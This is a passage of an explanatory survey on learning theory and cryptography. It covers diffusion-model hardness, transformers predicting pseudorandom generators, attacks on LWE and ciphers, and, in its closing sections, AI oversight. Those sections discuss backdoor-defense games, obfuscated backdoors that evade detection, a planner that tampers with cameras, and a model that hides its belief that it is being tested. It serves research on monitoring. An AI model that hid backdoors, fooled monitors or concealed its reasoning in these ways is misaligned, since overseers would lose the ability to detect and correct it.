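Chen's second result compares two learners that both have quantum computers. One receives ordinary samples, and the other receives quantum examples, which are superpositions of all possible samples. Let g now be a random function that both learners can query, let a be a secret string, and let the label of x be g(x)⊕g(x⊕a), so that x and x⊕a have the same label. The learner with quantum examples can use Daniel Simon's algorithm to find a from a number of examples proportional to n. It can then generate labelled examples by querying g twice for each.

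From an ordinary example, a learner can compute g(x⊕a), but finding a from this value requires inverting a random function, which takes too long even on a quantum computer. Without a, the learner's output is at distance almost 1 from the target. This is the first proof that quantum examples can make an infeasible learning task feasible for a learner that already has a quantum computer. The proof depends on the oracle for g, and proving a similar result without an oracle is an open problem.

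### How diffusion models generate data

Diffusion models, which include many image generators, don't calculate probabilities when they generate a sample. They use the score function, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the density:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x).

The score points in the direction the density rises fastest. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean m and variance v, it is (m − x)/v, which points towards the mean.

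Training adds Gaussian noise to the data. At noise level t, a data point x₀ becomes

x = e⁻ᵗx₀ + √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ)·z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise. A neural network learns to predict z from x. The best prediction is the average of z given x, and dividing it by −√(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) gives the score of the noisy data. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and gradually lowers the noise level. At each step it rescales the current point slightly, moves it along the estimated score, and adds a little fresh noise.

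In 2023 Sitan Chen, Sinho Chewi and colleagues proved that this procedure works for very general distributions. If the scores don't change too abruptly and the estimates have a root-mean-square error of ε at every noise level, the distribution of the samples is within about ε of the true distribution in total variation distance. The number of steps is polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε. Sampling therefore reduces to estimating the scores, but the theorem doesn't address how hard they are to estimate.

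### Layers in a secret direction

*Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) uses distributions called Gaussian pancakes to prove that estimating the score can be infeasible. These distributions look like a standard Gaussian in every direction except one secret direction u, along which the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers.

These distributions come from a continuous version of learning with errors (LWE). Each sample in continuous LWE consists of a Gaussian vector y and the number

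z = γ⟨u, y⟩ + e modulo 1,

where e is a small error. The task is to tell z from a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. If we keep only the samples with z close to 0, then γ⟨u, y⟩ is close to a whole number, so the remaining vectors y lie in layers perpendicular to u.

Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang proved in 2021 that telling the layered distribution from a plain Gaussian is as hard as worst-case lattice problems are for quantum computers. Their theorem requires γ to be at least 2√d in d dimensions, so with d = 100 the layers are at most an eighth of a standard deviation apart. In 2022 Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan gave a direct reduction from ordinary LWE, which allows wider spacing if LWE is hard for subexponential-time algorithms. If the layers are exponentially thin, however, lattice algorithms can find them efficiently.

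Song showed that accurate score estimates would reveal the layers. A standard Gaussian has the score −x at every noise level. Given estimated scores for some unknown data, we can draw random Gaussian points and measure how far the estimates are from −x. The difference is small if the data are Gaussian, but noticeable at some noise level if they are layered. If it were small at every level for layered data, the diffusion procedure would produce nearly Gaussian samples. But the 2023 theorem guarantees nearly layered samples, and the two distributions are far apart.

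An error proportional to 1/√(log d) is small enough for this test. So if the lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can estimate the scores of all layered Gaussians that accurately. Standard neural networks can approximate these scores, and polynomially many samples are enough for a learner with time to search all directions.

A model that ignored the layers and output plain Gaussian noise would pass every efficient test by anyone who doesn't know u, so Song's theorem doesn't mean that a diffusion model trained on this data would produce visibly bad samples. The Gaussian model fails only by the stricter standard of total variation distance. Access to an accurate diffusion model's scores would reveal the layers, but running a perfect sampler wouldn't.

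### Computing probabilities from the score

Accurate scores also yield probabilities. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) estimates the density at a point x₀ by adding noise to x₀ many times at different levels and measuring how well the model predicts the noise. The total squared error, suitably weighted and compared with a baseline that is the same for every point, equals −log p(x₀) up to a known constant. The density is therefore higher where the noise is easier to predict.

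We can check this for a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. At noise level t, the part of the error that depends on x₀ is e⁻²ᵗx₀². Integrating over t from 0 to infinity gives x₀²/2, which is right because the density is proportional to exp(−x₀²/2).

The resulting density estimates are within a factor of e^ε of the true density, except on a small share of the data. They don't have to add up to 1, so they may not form a probability distribution. They also require more accurate scores than sampling does. The error has to be smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors, so in 10,000 dimensions it has to be about 100 times smaller.

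This reduction lets earlier score estimation algorithms estimate densities too, including the one Khashayar Gatmiry, Jonathan Kelner and Holden Lee used to learn generators for a broad family of Gaussian mixtures. It also gives a second way to prove that score estimation is hard, since it must be hard wherever density estimation is. Each layer of a layered Gaussian is a flattened Gaussian, so these distributions are essentially mixtures of many Gaussians. Chewi and colleagues show that if LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can accurately estimate the scores of mixtures of dᶜ Gaussians in d dimensions, for any constant c > 0. Song's theorem is stronger in one respect, because it rules out even much less accurate estimates.

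Nobody knows whether learning a sampler for such mixtures is also cryptographically hard. The usual way to prove this would be to run the learned sampler and use its outputs to break the cryptographic assumption. Here even perfect samples are useless to an efficient attacker, so a proof would have to use the sampler's code.

### Which models give probabilities?

In practice, the design of a model determines whether we can compute the probabilities of its outputs. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, reviews five families:

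| Family | How it generates | Probability of a given output |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive models | One symbol at a time | Exact |
| Normalizing flows | Reversible transformation of random noise | Exact |
| Variational autoencoders | Decodes a random hidden vector | Lower bound |
| Diffusion models | Removes noise step by step | Lower bound, or an estimate from accurate scores |
| Generative adversarial networks | Transforms random noise | Not available |

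Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they calculate the probability of each symbol given the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. A normalizing flow starts with random noise whose density is known and applies a reversible transformation. To find the density of an output, we reverse the transformation and correct for how much it stretches space. If the noise is a single number and the transformation doubles it, the density is halved.

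A variational autoencoder can produce the same output from many hidden vectors, and adding up their contributions to the output's probability is usually infeasible, so training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability. A generative adversarial network trains one network to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real data, and neither network computes a density. Tewari describes recovering the density from a diffusion model's scores as typically intractable. Chewi and colleagues show that it takes only polynomial time if the scores are accurate enough, but a trained model's scores may not be.

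Requiring a model to compute exact probabilities restricts what it can generate. In Chen's labelled examples, an autoregressive model that outputs t, then b and then the label would have to compute the label from t, which means inverting g. A model that starts from hidden random bits can choose s first and label every example correctly. The autoregressive model could do the same if it wrote down s before the example. But the probability of the example alone would then be a sum over everything the model might have written first, and computing that sum would again mean inverting g.

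## If learning is hard in theory, why does machine learning work?

Neural networks learn from examples to recognise faces, translate between languages and write programs. Yet if one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can learn all small circuits, even if it only has to do slightly better than random guessing. These facts are compatible because practical tasks don't require a learner that works for all small circuits. The hardness proofs use functions with a random secret key, designed so that no efficient method can find a pattern in them. The rule that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs isn't such a function. A network can learn that rule and still do no better than chance on labels produced by a cipher.

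For the same reason, the success of machine learning doesn't threaten cryptography. A learner that worked for all small circuits would break every standard cipher, but no practical training method is guaranteed to work for all of them. Goldberg and colleagues note that their survey mostly concerns unrestricted polynomial-size circuits or all samplable distributions, and that more restricted tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. We can't infer from the theorems which restrictions natural tasks satisfy.

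### Properties that could help

Natural data may contain partial patterns that a learner can pick up one at a time. A language model that has learned only which words are common predicts better than chance, and learning some grammar improves its predictions further. With a parity function, however, knowing all but one of the relevant bits is no better than knowing none. Natural data also mix easy examples with hard ones, and sometimes include intermediate steps, as in a worked solution. Small changes to natural inputs usually leave the answer the same, as when one pixel changes in a photograph of a cat, whereas flipping one relevant bit always changes the value of a parity function.

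Some evidence suggests that each of these properties makes learning easier. Networks can learn long parities from worked steps, and Koehler and Wu proved that matching a halfspace becomes easier if its inputs are slightly noisy. Experiments with random number generators suggest that partial patterns and easy examples also help. But all this evidence comes from theorems or artificial tasks, and it is less clear how much each property contributes to learning from text or images. Finzi and colleagues' measurements suggest that some natural data have a great deal of learnable structure, but don't show which property makes it learnable. Data can't be learnable just because an efficient process produced them, since efficient programs also produce ciphertexts.

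### Predicting random number generators

A linear congruential generator multiplies the current number by a, adds c and takes the remainder modulo m. The toy generator used earlier is an example, with a = 5, c = 3 and m = 8. Starting from 3, its numbers are 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1 and 0, or in binary

011, 010, 101, 100, 111, 110, 001, 000.

The last bit alternates, and the last two bits repeat every four steps. Only the first bit takes all eight steps to repeat. In general, if m is a power of two and the generator runs through all m numbers before repeating, the k-th lowest bit repeats every 2ᵏ steps.

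Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) found in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* that transformers exploit this weakness. With m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained on 100,000 sequences, learned to predict sequences whose values of a and c were not in the training data. Its accuracy jumped each time the length of the sequence seen so far reached a power of two. At those points, the network could copy the lowest k bits from the number 2ᵏ steps back, and it used other earlier numbers to work out the higher bits.

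Two-layer transformers learned generators with moduli up to 2³². The number of terms they needed as input to predict perfectly grew only as about m^(1/4), where m is the modulus. The task was harder when the modulus was also new. A six-layer transformer trained on about four million sequences reached 60% accuracy, the threshold for success in this task, for moduli up to 2¹⁶. In smaller tests, networks with fewer than three layers did much worse.

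The networks first learned to copy sequences short enough to repeat within the input they saw, and later learned the rule that generated the longer ones. Training on long sequences alone also worked.

Easier data mattered more for permuted congruential generators, which Tao and Barkeshli (2025) studied in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*. NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical computing, uses such a generator by default. The generator's hidden state follows the linear rule above, but each output is a scrambled and shortened version of the state. The top bits of the state control part of the scrambling, which gives every output bit the longest possible period.

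Four-layer transformers still learned to predict these outputs. For the largest modulus, 2²², the network had 52 million parameters and trained on about 5.4 billion outputs. Even when the output was just the top bit of an unscrambled 16-bit state, a network reached 95% accuracy by the 256th bit.

At a modulus of 2²⁰, a network trained directly reached only 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. It learned the task when it started from the weights of a network trained on a smaller modulus. Mixing in sequences from a smaller modulus also helped, even though they made up only 1% of the data at first and none by the end. In a test at 2¹⁸, a small share of easier sequences improved the results even when the network never learned to predict them.

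The networks needed about ½√m outputs from a generator with modulus m to reach 90% accuracy, which is 128 outputs for a modulus of 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²². NumPy's generator has a modulus of 2¹²⁸, so if the trend continued, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs.

Yet NumPy's generator isn't secure. In 2020, Charles Bouillaguet, Florette Martinez and Julia Sauvage published an attack that recovers the hidden state of this type of generator from 64 outputs, in at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. Their attack is given the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling method, whereas the networks had to learn the rules from data. The limit that Tao and Barkeshli found is therefore a limit of their training method, and is little evidence of how hard the generator is to break.

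The same is true of the Mersenne Twister, another common generator. In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025), a transformer predicted 8-bit and 12-bit sequences from it with 70% to 80% accuracy. The Mersenne Twister's operations are all linear modulo 2, so anyone who sees 624 full outputs in a row can compute every later one exactly.

### Sparse secrets and few rounds

Unlike these generators, learning with errors (LWE) is a basis for real encryption. Emily Wenger and colleagues attacked it with a transformer in *SALSA* (2022). They trained the network to predict the right-hand side b from the coefficients a, using equations that shared the same secret. If the network does better than chance, it must have learned something about the secret, and chosen inputs can then reveal it. According to *SALSA PICANTE* (2023), the attack worked on secrets of up to 128 bits, but only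 if at most four of the bits were ones.

Later versions first apply lattice reduction, which combines equations so that their coefficients become smaller. Starting from 4n equations for a secret of n numbers, an attacker can combine random subsets to produce millions of training examples. *NoMod* (2025) reports that, with this step, the 2023 attack recovered 350-bit secrets in which about a tenth of the bits were ones.

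Sparse secrets are easier to learn because the sum ⟨a, s⟩ has fewer nonzero terms and is less likely to wrap around the modulus. Suppose lattice reduction cuts the typical size of the coefficients by 60%, and the secret has nine ones and many zeros. The sum then stays between −q/2 and q/2 about 85% of the time, so most equations behave like ordinary noisy linear equations. With 350 ones, the sum would typically be about 2q in size, and its remainder modulo q would look uniformly random.

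Lattice reduction also works less well with a small modulus. For secrets of 512 numbers in the *TAPAS* data (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025), it reduced the spread of the coefficients to about 40% of its original value with a 41-bit modulus, but only to about 90% with a 12-bit modulus. Kyber, an LWE-based encryption system that the US standards agency NIST standardised in 2024, uses a 12-bit modulus.

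*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) compared several attacks on Kyber's smallest standard parameters, but with artificially sparse secrets. SALSA and an attack called Cool&Cruel recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero numbers in 28 to 36 hours, while a standard lattice attack had recovered none after more than 1,100 hours. A real Kyber secret with these parameters has 512 numbers, about 350 of them nonzero.

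Cool&Cruel achieves this without a neural network. After lattice reduction, some coefficients are still large and the rest are small. The attack uses brute force to guess the secret numbers that correspond to the large coefficients, then finds the others by linear regression. Much of the success of these attacks therefore seems to come from lattice reduction and sparse secrets.

In 2019, Aron Gohr used neural networks against Speck-32/64, a cipher that encrypts 32 bits at a time by repeating a simple scrambling step for 22 rounds. He trained the networks on ten million examples to tell random data from pairs of ciphertexts whose original messages differed in a fixed way. The networks were about 93% accurate after five rounds of encryption and 51% accurate after eight.

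| Target | Weakness | Networks succeeded up to | In practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential generators | Low bits repeat quickly | Modulus 2³² | Modulus 2³² in some older software |
| Permuted congruential generators | Scrambling leaves some of these patterns | Modulus 2²² | Modulus 2¹²⁸ in NumPy |
| LWE with Kyber's smallest parameters | Few nonzero numbers in the secret | 11 of 512 nonzero | About 350 of 512 nonzero |
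| Speck-32/64 | Some differences between messages leave traces for a few rounds | 8 rounds | 22 rounds |

In each case, training worked while some simple regularity remained, and failed or required far more resources as the parameters grew. None of these networks broke a cryptographic system at full strength.

### Attacks by language models

Language models can also attack ciphers by reading their code and writing attack programs, as human experts do. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them entries in past NIST competitions. Each model had to write a program that wins a game against another program, which holds the secret key.

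The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes for which practical attacks were already known. They broke between 6 and 12 of the other 142 at full strength. Two models independently found how to recover the full 128-bit key of the SpoC cipher from just two queries, an attack that Fluri and colleagues believe to be new. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds. Neither attack affects systems in use.

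These results don't conflict with the theorems about learning. The models found flaws in particular designs, and a flawed cipher doesn't give the pseudorandom functions that the theorems need.

### Seeds that came from a clock

In October 2026, a Claude model solved an old puzzle about data that looked random. ECDSA is a widely used standard for digital signatures based on elliptic curves. In 2000, NIST published a set of curves for it, each derived by hashing a 160-bit seed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation, and some people suspected that it had searched for seeds that produced secretly weak curves. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best earlier explanation was that an NSA employee had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

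The model found the real source of the seeds, and Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator started from the current time in seconds. The NSA's program tried each successive 20 bytes of output as a seed until it found a suitable curve. For the popular curve P-256, the starting time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd the program tried.

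drand48 is a linear congruential generator with a modulus of 2⁴⁸, but the choice of starting value made it even easier to trace. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so a computer can quickly try them all. The P-256 seed looks like 160 random bits, yet about 26 bits are enough to give the time and 11 more to give its place in the sequence. If the NSA had instead started a secure generator from 128 coin flips, nobody could feasibly have traced the seeds this way.

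The discovery makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible, and it doesn't weaken the curves, since the seeds were always public. Valsorda estimates that the NSA had barely 30 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, even if it could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves. The best-known proposal for how it might have planted a weakness needed about 70 bits. The program seems to have skipped about half of the seeds that met all the known criteria, for reasons that remain unexplained.

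### Fixed key sizes

The theorems describe what happens as keys and inputs grow, but real ciphers have fixed key lengths, and real networks train on fixed amounts of data. For any fixed key length, an attacker could in principle store every answer in a huge table and look one up in a constant number of steps.

Cryptographers therefore judge a real cipher by the cost of the best known attack. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. Fluri and colleagues list the costs for versions with fewer rounds, which a computer that performs a billion steps per second would convert into very different waiting times:

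| Rounds of AES | Steps in the best known attack | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 2¹⁶ | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 6 | About 2⁴⁰ | 18 minutes |
| 7 | About 2⁹⁹ | 20 trillion years |

One more round can therefore make an easy attack infeasible. But these are only the best published attacks, and a new idea could lower the figures.

Suppose a network trained on AES outputs under an unknown key could predict one bit of the output on new inputs with 51% accuracy. Training it would then be an attack on AES. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys takes at least 270 billion times as many steps as a training run of 10²⁷ (about 2⁹⁰) operations, so the network could succeed only by exploiting a weakness in AES that allows a much faster attack than trying every key. Nobody has published such a weakness, but the theorems don't rule one out.

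Success on small problems can also be misleading. When Tao and Barkeshli increased the modulus from 2¹⁶ to 2²², the number of outputs a network needed rose only from 128 to 1,024. But this number doubles with every two bits added to the state, so it grows exponentially. A learner can also be too slow to use even if it is efficient in theory. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps runs in polynomial time, but for n = 1,000 it would need 10³⁰ steps, more than the best known attack on seven-round AES.

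## What do these results say an overseer can and cannot infer?

In this section, an overseer is anyone who tries to work out, with a feasible amount of computation, what an AI system will do and why. An overseer may see only the system's behaviour or may also have its code, which for a neural network includes the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well we can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. How monitorable a system can be depends partly on whether one-way functions exist.

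### If one-way functions don't exist

If one-way functions don't exist, an overseer could predict almost any system from its behaviour alone, by universal extrapolation. The number of observations needed is proportional to the length of the system's hidden description. A network with about 60 billion 16-bit weights has about 10¹² hidden bits. With ε = δ = 0.1, the overseer would need about 10¹⁵ observations, ignoring constants, which would take 32 years at a million per second. In the definition that Goldberg and colleagues use, the time the system spends computing between outputs affects only the overseer's computing time, not the number of observations.

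An overseer who has the weights needs far fewer observations. If only a 1,000-bit secret is unknown, such as the contents of the system's memory, about a million observations are enough. Training records could help almost as much. If the training code, the data and a 64-bit random seed determine the weights, an overseer who has the code and data is missing only the seed, and the bound falls to 64,000 observations. However, the overseer's algorithm would have to take the whole training run into account.

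These guarantees hold only on average. If a system misbehaves on one input in a billion, a model that predicts it never misbehaves is still almost perfectly accurate. An overseer would need to test about three billion random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes this as an obstacle to training a model against a catastrophe detector. Another obstacle is that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

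Having the code doesn't guarantee that an overseer can find the rare inputs that cause misbehaviour. If P equalled NP, the overseer could find them efficiently, provided that misbehaviour is easy to recognise. The absence of one-way functions guarantees only inverters that work on typical outputs, so an overseer using them might still miss a failure that occurs on one input in a billion.

An overseer also can't infer how a system works from correct predictions of its behavior, because the program that universal extrapolation finds may work quite differently from the real system. For example, an overseer could correctly predict that a security camera will show a diamond in a vault without learning whether the diamond is really there.

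### A game with a hidden trigger

If one-way functions exist, no efficient overseer can predict every system from its behaviour. If public-key encryption also exists, even having the code isn't always enough. But an overseer may only need to know whether the system behaves abnormally on the current input, and this can be easier than predicting the system.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game. A backdoor is a change to a function that alters its output on a secret input, the trigger, and on almost no others. The game uses a fixed class of functions with outputs 0 and 1:

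1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from the distribution gives the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

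The defender sees the function's full description and can draw random inputs. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The game would be hopeless for the defender if the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger x*. For example, if the functions are those that equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, the attacker could make f equal 1 at x* and f* equal 1 at another random point. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function that equals 1 at a random point, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

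### Defence by learning

How well a defender with unlimited time can do depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Parity functions on n bits, for example, have VC dimension n. They can give any labels to the n strings with a single 1, but there are only 2ⁿ parities, too few to label n + 1 inputs in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible error rate is proportional to dε, up to the 50% error rate of guessing. Defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

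The defender learns a fresh copy of the function it was given and checks whether the copy agrees with the function on the suspicious input. For example, if d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender labels about 200,000 random inputs with the function, uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input, and repeats this many times with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's output, the defender reports a backdoor.

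There is at most a 20% chance that a sample of 200,000 inputs includes one whose label the attacker changed. Otherwise, all the sample's labels match the original function f. The attacker chose f without knowing the trigger, which is a random input, so a good predictor works as well on the trigger as on any other random input. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's method predicts f's label for the trigger with an error of at most d/200,000, or 0.5%. With enough votes, the defender misses a backdoor at most about 2% of the time and raises a false alarm at most about 1% of the time.

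No defender can cope with much larger changes. If ε is 1/d, the attacker can spread the inputs evenly over d points that the class can label in every possible way, label those points at random, and flip the trigger's label to get the backdoored function. The original and backdoored functions then both have random labels, so the defender can't tell them apart.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's predictor takes exponential time, but an efficient PAC learner can replace it. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if ε is small enough that the learner's samples usually miss the changed inputs. If the learner uses 10,000 examples, ε must be at most about one in 50,000.

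The converse is false, at least relative to a random oracle. In a large collection of random functions, each with a short name, any two functions differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no valid f* to choose, and the defender wins automatically, yet no efficient learner can predict a random function. To make the game less one-sided, we can let each function's description include one exception, an input with its own label. The attacker can now add a backdoor, but the defender can check the description to see whether the given input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar class exists without the oracle if one-way functions exist.

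### Defence by reading the code

Decision trees are a more natural example of a class where defence is faster than learning. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. The defender follows the given input down the given tree and reports a backdoor if the leaf is at depth 30 or more.

To see why this works, suppose the trigger reaches depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. Any input that matches the trigger on the bits tested along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the two trees disagree on it. At least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs match in this way, so a + b must be at least 60. The trigger is random with respect to the original tree, so it reaches depth 30 or more there with probability at most 1,000/2³⁰, about one in a million. So a is almost always below 30, in which case b is above 30 and the defender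 notices.

This test takes one pass down the tree and needs no examples. Nobody knows whether an efficient learner can learn such trees from uniformly random examples. An efficient learner can learn them with membership queries, which a defender who has the tree can answer itself, but this takes far longer than a single pass. By Vardi's theorem, decision trees are hard to learn if learning with errors is hard enough, but the theorem covers only input distributions that are far from uniform, and the proof for the depth test doesn't apply to those. So it is still open whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

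They call the depth test a mechanistic defence because it uses how the tree computes its answer. Such tests can fail when a function is written in a form that hides the backdoor. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula that defeats one such test, which checks whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. The formula computes "xₙ₋₁ and xₙ" correctly on every input but one, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula exposes the backdoor as a separate condition that requires n − 1 bits all to be 1.

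No efficient defence against backdoors works for all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and secure program obfuscation exist. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but efficient observers can't tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, an efficient defender can't do noticeably better than guessing, even if the backdoor changes the output on only one input. Shafi Goldwasser and various co-authors have also proved that no efficient test can tell certain backdoored models from clean ones, and that no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt to certain models. An overseer may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it, and Goldwasser's group has shown how to do so for some simple or smooth functions.

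### Two reasons for the same output

Backdoors are an analogy for a more general problem, in which a system produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this problem with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. We want to know whether the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault, or because someone will tamper with the cameras.

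In 2022 Paul Christiano asked whether an efficient algorithm can always distinguish two sufficiently different mechanisms behind the same output. He knew of no clear counterexample, and the closest he had found was Fermat's test for prime numbers. The test picks a random a below n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a. For n = 15 and a = 2, the remainder is 8, so 15 isn't prime.

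A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor of 561. There are 78,498 primes below a million and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so someone who tried the test on random numbers would probably conclude that it detects primes.

The test can mislead us when we use it to search. Suppose we want a multiple of 3, larger than 3, that passes the test repeatedly. No prime qualifies, so the search returns 561, which is composite. Similarly, a planner that searches for actions predicted to leave the cameras showing the diamond might choose one that tampers with the cameras. If the predictor works like Fermat's test, nothing in its calculation distinguishes tampering from the diamond actually being there.

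A better test for primes, developed by Gary Miller and Michael Rabin in the 1970s, can show that 561 is not prime. The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, and for a prime, only 1 and −1 have that property. But there is no obvious way to derive this test automatically from Fermat's. Christiano guessed that there was about a 20% chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If the claim is false, no efficient test can distinguish some mechanisms, and interpretability research has this problem as much as any other method.

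In *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies*, Benton pointed out that the question has two versions. The weaker version requires only that an efficient algorithm for telling the mechanisms apart exists, while the stronger one also requires an efficient way to construct that algorithm from the model. For primes, the weaker version is true, but nobody knows a general method that would give the stronger one. Christiano replied that the stronger version is implausible as stated, because the model could be an obfuscated circuit. But whoever finds an obfuscated circuit could just as easily have found the plain one. He therefore hoped for a method that also receives advice about the model that is no harder to learn than the model itself.

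Another commenter saw this as a problem of capability, since a system that has never seen a Carmichael number can't be expected to recognise one. Christiano answered that a system can cause tampering without recognising it, just by trying many actions and picking one that looks good. He also considered ways to avoid the question, such as making the cameras so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier. A third commenter proposed hiding a cryptographic key inside the diamond so that the cameras could continually verify its identity.

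### From hard cases to trained models

The theorem about circuits rules out an efficient detector that works on every circuit. It matters in practice only if training produces circuits like the ones in the proof, and there are good reasons to doubt that. The proof relies on an attacker who draws a random secret and deliberately hides it, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that their construction would arise by itself. Gradient descent has trouble learning even long parities, so it would probably not find a working cipher.

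An overseer can also have information that the defender in the game lacks. A defender who knew the secret used to build the obfuscated circuit could easily detect the trigger. The developers of a network can record its training data, its random seeds and every intermediate version of its weights.

But a network can be hard to understand without any cryptography. Fermat's test contains no secret, and a complete record of how someone discovered it wouldn't include a better test. The game also makes defence too easy in one way, because its triggers are random. A model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere may misbehave on inputs that are far from random. Defence by learning is particularly doubtful here, because if training produced the bad behaviour once, training a fresh copy on the model's outputs could produce it again. The argument about gradient descent doesn't apply to a person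 who alters a model on purpose.

The theorems are therefore weak evidence that trained models are impossible to inspect. The more serious worry is that the right test may exist but nobody knows how to find it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the Alignment Research Center's current plan for addressing this problem. The group hopes to detect structure as it enters the model during training, and to turn that structure into advice for an algorithm that estimates how the model behaves. The algorithm would estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without needing an observed example, and developers could then train the model to reduce that estimate. The group doesn't yet have all the components it needs.

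The teams that study real models have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks towards problems where it could measure progress. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work that can improve safety within 18 months.

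Methods that examine a model's internal activity are becoming more important, partly because an overseer who reads only what a model writes will miss more of what it computes. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

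One such method, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other techniques supported these findings. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents given the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

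So an overseer can read at least some hidden properties of trained models, even without a record of how they arose. But the training rewards descriptions only for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true. A description could in principle carry information in its choice of words that a human reader would miss. The tests also covered a limited number of cases, so they can't show how often the method would miss something rare. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models in production, but Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
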